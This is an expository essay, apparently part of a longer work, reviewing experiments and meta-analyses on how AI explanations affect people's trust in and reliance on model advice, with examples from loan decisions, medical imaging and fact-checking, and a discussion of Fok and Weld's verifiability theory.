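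The developer of a frontier model comes closest to needing to re-trace, understand and explain the model's decisions. It has no supplier to rely on, and it must decide whether to give the model more access before there is any record of how the model uses it. Even so, interpretability isn't the developer's only basis for trust, because it can justify limited trust by showing that the model can't do much damage. Once the model can do a lot of damage, the developer will need to know a good deal about what happens inside it, and current methods don't yet reveal enough. Until they do, the developer has good grounds to trust the model only with work where someone would notice a failure in time to undo it.

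## What experiments show about explanations and trust

Philosophers can argue about when people should trust a model, but finding out how explanations change people's trust takes experiments. Many such experiments have been run, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as trust.

### Three ways to measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "The tool is very reliable". Like the System Causability Scale, it records opinions. Researchers can also observe behaviour by counting how often people follow a model's advice. Raees and Papangelis distinguish between how often people agree with the advice and how often they change their minds after seeing it.

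Neither count takes into account whether the advice was right. Measures of *appropriate reliance* do, defining over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

Suppose four loan officers each receive 100 recommendations from the same model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| Officer | Rated trust (1–5) | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
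|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Clara | 3 | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| David | 3 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Ben distrusts the model, but his manager makes him follow it, so he behaves exactly like Anna. Clara and David give the same rating and follow the same amount of advice, but they reject different advice. The advice Clara rejects is mostly wrong, so she does better than the model would alone. David rejects a fifth of both the right and the wrong advice, as if he were choosing at random, and does worse than the model would alone.

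Suppose an explanation persuades David to behave like Anna. His rated trust, his reliance and even his accuracy would go up, although he would now accept every one of the model's mistakes. If an experiment reports only these three measures, readers can't tell this change from a real improvement.

It also matters what people would have decided without the model. If Clara had already decided to refuse an applicant, correct advice to refuse changed nothing. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice. Many of them then calculate two rates:

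relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results. Two borrowers may have identical files and get the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied on the model appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relied on her own judgment or the model's, whichever was more likely to be right. This standard is fairer to her, but it requires knowing how good she and the model each are at cases of that kind.

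### Experiments from 2016 to 2023

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports one of the field's best-known experiments. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's behavior on similar inputs. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

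This is a good result, because the classifier deserved less trust. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also obvious once LIME had highlighted the snow.

In a harder experiment, the same researchers asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to compare explanations from two versions of the program that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism. The original version correctly sorted 94 per cent of posts from the same collection but only 57 per cent of new web pages on the subject. The other version, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored 89 and 69 per cent. Most crowdworkers picked the second version as the one that would work better in the real world. Had they gone by accuracy on the posts alone, they would have picked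 the original.

In both experiments, people judged a whole model that had a serious fault. In later studies, people more often had to decide whether to accept a single piece of advice, and explanations helped them less.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in 2021. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw how it calculated the prediction from two or eight facts about the apartment. People who saw the calculation with two facts were best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better, but they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them. The model badly overpriced one apartment that had an odd combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation were less likely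 to correct this mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with a model that was about as accurate as the participants. Crowdworkers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Explanations didn't improve their results any more than showing how confident the model was. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which moved them towards Anna rather than Clara.

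Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2023, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system, which sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Following a marked path takes much less effort than solving a hard maze, but hardly less than solving an easy one.

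### What the meta-analyses found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure different things, it first converts each result to a common scale, here a number called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

A value of g = 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically are from their average. The full formula includes a small correction for studies with few participants.

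Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

The relative skill of the people and the model mattered more. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, the model alone was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule a model.

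In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up analysis on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The main pattern was the same. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison.

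This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because they compared many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. David's case suggests another reason for caution. When a model is better than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

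### Recent studies of ratings and choices

One recent experiment used the kind of decision that a refused applicant cares about. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people review loan applications with two models, one about 90 per cent accurate and one about 65 per cent. The average trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose with the amount of explanation:

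| Explanation | Average rated trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Importance of each feature | 3.51 |
| More detailed, with context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, with questions from the user | 4.22 |

The pattern is less convincing than it looks because the study had only 15 participants, about four for each kind of explanation. One enthusiastic person could have changed an average considerably. Sunny says the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, which can't be right for a comparison of four such small groups. The averages also don't separate the good model from the bad one. Participants were more willing to accept the bad model if they could interpret or question its reasoning, so the explanations may have raised trust when they should have lowered it.

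A larger study found no such rise. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to judge models that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures, and the other also saw a map of the cases in which a model was uncertain, with examples. The map increased neither satisfaction nor trust. The accuracy figures alone were already quite useful. After a short explanation of what they meant, people placed more trust in a model that scored 95 per cent in one test and 90 in another than in one that scored 99 and 80, which had probably memorised its training examples.

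#### Single values and ranges

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with ratings by making people choose. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did this with 236 people who estimated house prices. One group got no explanations, another got feature importance scores, and the other two got counterfactual explanations. A *point* counterfactual gives a single value, such as "with a floor area of 120 square metres, the predicted price would have been above 400,000". An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres.

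The experiment had three parts. First, people estimated house prices while seeing the model's prediction and explanation. The group with intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations, while the other two groups did not. Next, people saw only the facts about a house and guessed the model's prediction. No group did significantly better than another. Finally, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. Again, only the group with intervals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations.

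Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals improve both understanding and trust. But in the second part of the experiment, the group with intervals was not significantly better at predicting what the model would do, which is a problem for the claim about understanding. Intervals seem to have helped people use predictions they could see, without teaching them how the model worked.

The claim about trust is better supported, since people acted on that trust. Relying on the model was sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment doesn't show whether intervals would help people recognise a bad prediction. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. All the groups then chose the model more than half the time, perhaps because they had less information themselves.

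#### Evidence and explanations

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to check, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. One group saw explanations of the system's verdicts, another saw explanations of why it was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdicts and a percentage for certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its answer on.

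People accepted correct verdicts 73 per cent of the time and wrong ones 36 per cent of the time. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect these rates or how much people said they trusted the system. People reported using the documents more than anything else, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Those without a written explanation were the most likely to do so.

People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more. The correlation was −0.29, so differences in trust accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in using evidence. It is also unclear which caused which, because participants were asked about trust at the end, after they had read the evidence. Some wrote that they checked because they didn't trust the system, but others lost trust when its verdict contradicted the documents.

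Across all participants, trust correlated with following the system's advice at 0.425. The paper also reports a negative correlation for each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The three numbers average −0.29, so they may be the correlations between trust and using evidence.

#### A survey of people's own AI systems

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they already used, whereas participants in experiments usually use the model for the first time that day. People who thought their system gave good explanations and was transparent about how it worked were more likely to say they understood it, and those who said they understood it trusted it more. But trust was more strongly related to how accurate they thought the system was (standardised coefficient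 0.49) than to how well they felt they understood it (0.39). Among people who felt they understood the system equally well, those who rated its accuracy one standard deviation higher tended to rate their trust about half a standard deviation higher.

All of these are people's opinions, collected in one questionnaire, and people who like a system may rate it highly on everything. Even whether people's trust fitted the system's performance was measured by asking them. Those who trusted their system more were also more confident that their trust was justified, which one would expect from Anna as well as Clara. Rehman acknowledges this and doesn't claim that explanations caused the trust.

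### Doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians know more about their cases than crowdworkers do, so they might make better use of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnoses improved in 23 of 34 studies, while four found no significant change in accuracy. In one study, explanations that used example cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but the clinicians received AI assistance as well as heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not have caused the improvement. Counting successful studies also gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and doesn't show how large the benefits were.

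Few studies check whether clinicians trust the right advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which only 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI system's competence. One of the 11 varied whether the recommendations were correct and found that, overall, explanations helped clinicians accept correct ones and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported some over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

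Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of a biased model in a randomised study in 2023. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heatmaps. The researchers also tested biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the heatmaps were not an effective warning of the bias, even for trained clinicians.

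Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that trust, reliance and performance varied among ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. With only ten people, it would be hard to predict who benefits from explanations. Part of the variation between studies may come from differences in the explanations. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it.

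### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision to the extent that it lets her verify the model's answer. A path through a maze does this, since anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of important features usually doesn't, because it describes how the model reached its answer, and a wrong answer can come from reasonable-looking features.

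On this theory, the task matters as well as the form of explanation. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can accept the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

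Fok and Weld tested the theory against 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for *complementary performance*, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. By their count, all five explanations that allowed checking led to it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the model's advice and its confidence. These results fit the theory very well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. A stricter test would have people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

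Fok and Weld also use the theory to make predictions in advance, so the predictions can't have been fitted to the results. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. They predict that drawing the path to the model's choice won't help much, because another exit might be nearer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help.

The results of most of the experiments above are consistent with the theory. The calculations in the apartment study and the highlighted words in the review study didn't let people check the answer, and neither helped people reject bad advice. The wolf and husky study doesn't contradict the theory, because Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases, and the students were judging a whole model.

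The fact-checking study seems to support the theory, because people relied on documents that let them check the verdicts. But all three groups had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Even with the documents, people over-relied on the verdicts, accepting more than a third of the wrong ones.

The house-price study is harder to reconcile with the theory. An interval of floor areas doesn't show what a house is really worth, yet people given intervals made better estimates. Their estimates may just have moved closer to those of a model that was more accurate than they were, which wouldn't count as complementary performance. But an explanation that makes people follow a better model is still useful to them, so the theory is too strict if it rules out help from explanations that don't allow checking.

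The meta-analyses can't settle the matter because they recorded whether there was an explanation, but not whether it made checking easier. If only explanations that allow checking help, the average effect across all explanations could easily be close to zero.

The theory is rather discouraging for a loan officer. She can't check a prediction that an applicant will default, because the outcome isn't known yet. An explanation could still help her check the inputs. If it shows that the prediction was based mainly on debts of 14,000, she can compare that figure with the applicant's bank statement and find that it was entered with an extra zero.

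Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as long as the person can check the answer. That makes sense for someone receiving advice. If a model found the exit of a maze by a method nobody understands and then drew a path to it, the path would be just as easy to follow. But the path wouldn't show why the model chose that exit, which is the kind of thing a refused applicant wants to know.

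### From the laboratory to daily work

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Almost half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Crowdworkers have little to lose from a wrong answer, so they may check the AI's answers less carefully than a loan officer who has to defend her decisions. But they may also check more carefully because they know they are being studied.

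The same review suggests that changing how people work can help more than changing the explanation. Some studies reduced over-reliance with *cognitive forcing*, for example by having people make their own decision before seeing the model's advice. Explanations based on features or examples more often had no effect. Cognitive forcing takes time, however, so a bank that bought a model to save time may not want to use it.

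Most of the experiments are also short. The fact-checking study took about 30 minutes and the house-price study took no longer, so people had little opportunity to learn when a model tends to fail. Mistakes were also much more common than they would be in a good product. Half the verdicts in the fact-checking study were wrong, which gave people a strong reason to look at the evidence. If a bank's model is wrong once in 100 cases and checking each case takes two minutes, an officer spends more than three hours, on average, to find one mistake. She might check carefully in her first week and hardly at all after six months, and researchers could not observe that change in a half-hour experiment.
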